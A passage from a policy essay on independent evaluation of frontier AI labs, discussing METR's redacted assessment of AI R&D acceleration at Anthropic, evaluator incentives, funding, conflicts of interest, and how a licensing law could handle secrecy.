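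Outsiders can check little of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions at the top and describes the kinds of evidence METR had to leave out. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk.

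Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a good reason to withhold the evidence from rivals, but not from a government that can protect secrets. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

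### Making private evaluation work

Evaluators would lose much of their incentive to be lenient if they were assigned at random, paid from a common fund and checked by government retests. A regulator could also hide a known weakness in a copy of a model and see whether the evaluator finds it. If developers keep the right to choose their evaluators, the law could at least require them to disclose every evaluator they approached, so that a developer couldn't quietly drop one that was about to fail its model. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident also has a reason to demand a strict evaluator, though insurers cover little of the damage from a catastrophe.

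Finding enough evaluators may be harder. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents and to leave some unread. He would still rather have the six than nobody, and regards the arrangement as a pilot.

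Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's share alone would average $200 million a year, 20 times CAISI's regular budget. But private evaluators will recruit from the same small group of experts as CAISI, and a government that loses its testers can't recheck the evaluators' work. Congress could set aside part of any levy on developers for public testers, and license evaluators that test for hacking before licensing others. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* predicts that AI agents will let small teams do far more. That would help, though an evaluator would need to be careful about using an agent built by the developer it was testing.

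Evaluators can have close ties to developers without being paid by them. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it acknowledges on its *Featured Research* page that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (free use of their models). A developer that disliked a report could be less generous next time. So far METR has been willing to take that risk. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access than before. But one developer's tolerance of criticism does little to protect evaluators elsewhere.

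Accenture's position is more awkward, because it earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic also concedes that there is no settled way to fund them. A law could give licensed evaluators a right of access that no developer could withdraw, which would protect a critical evaluator better than a contract the developer might not renew. The law could also bar evaluators from selling other services to the companies they test. Even then, evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for years may start to think like them, as some Boeing employees who certified planes for the FAA may have done. Replacing part of the team each year would reduce that risk while keeping some experienced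 evaluators.

Secrecy needs a different remedy, because some of it is justified. The October terms improve on those of the November study because Anthropic can no longer redact the embedded team's reports at will. But Anthropic still decides what falls within the permitted categories, and METR can only complain. Under a licensing law, the regulator would receive the complete report and decide disputed redactions, while the public would see the conclusions and a description of what was missing. The regulator would have to guard the report closely, since a leak would give other developers the roadmap that McCandlish wants to keep from them.
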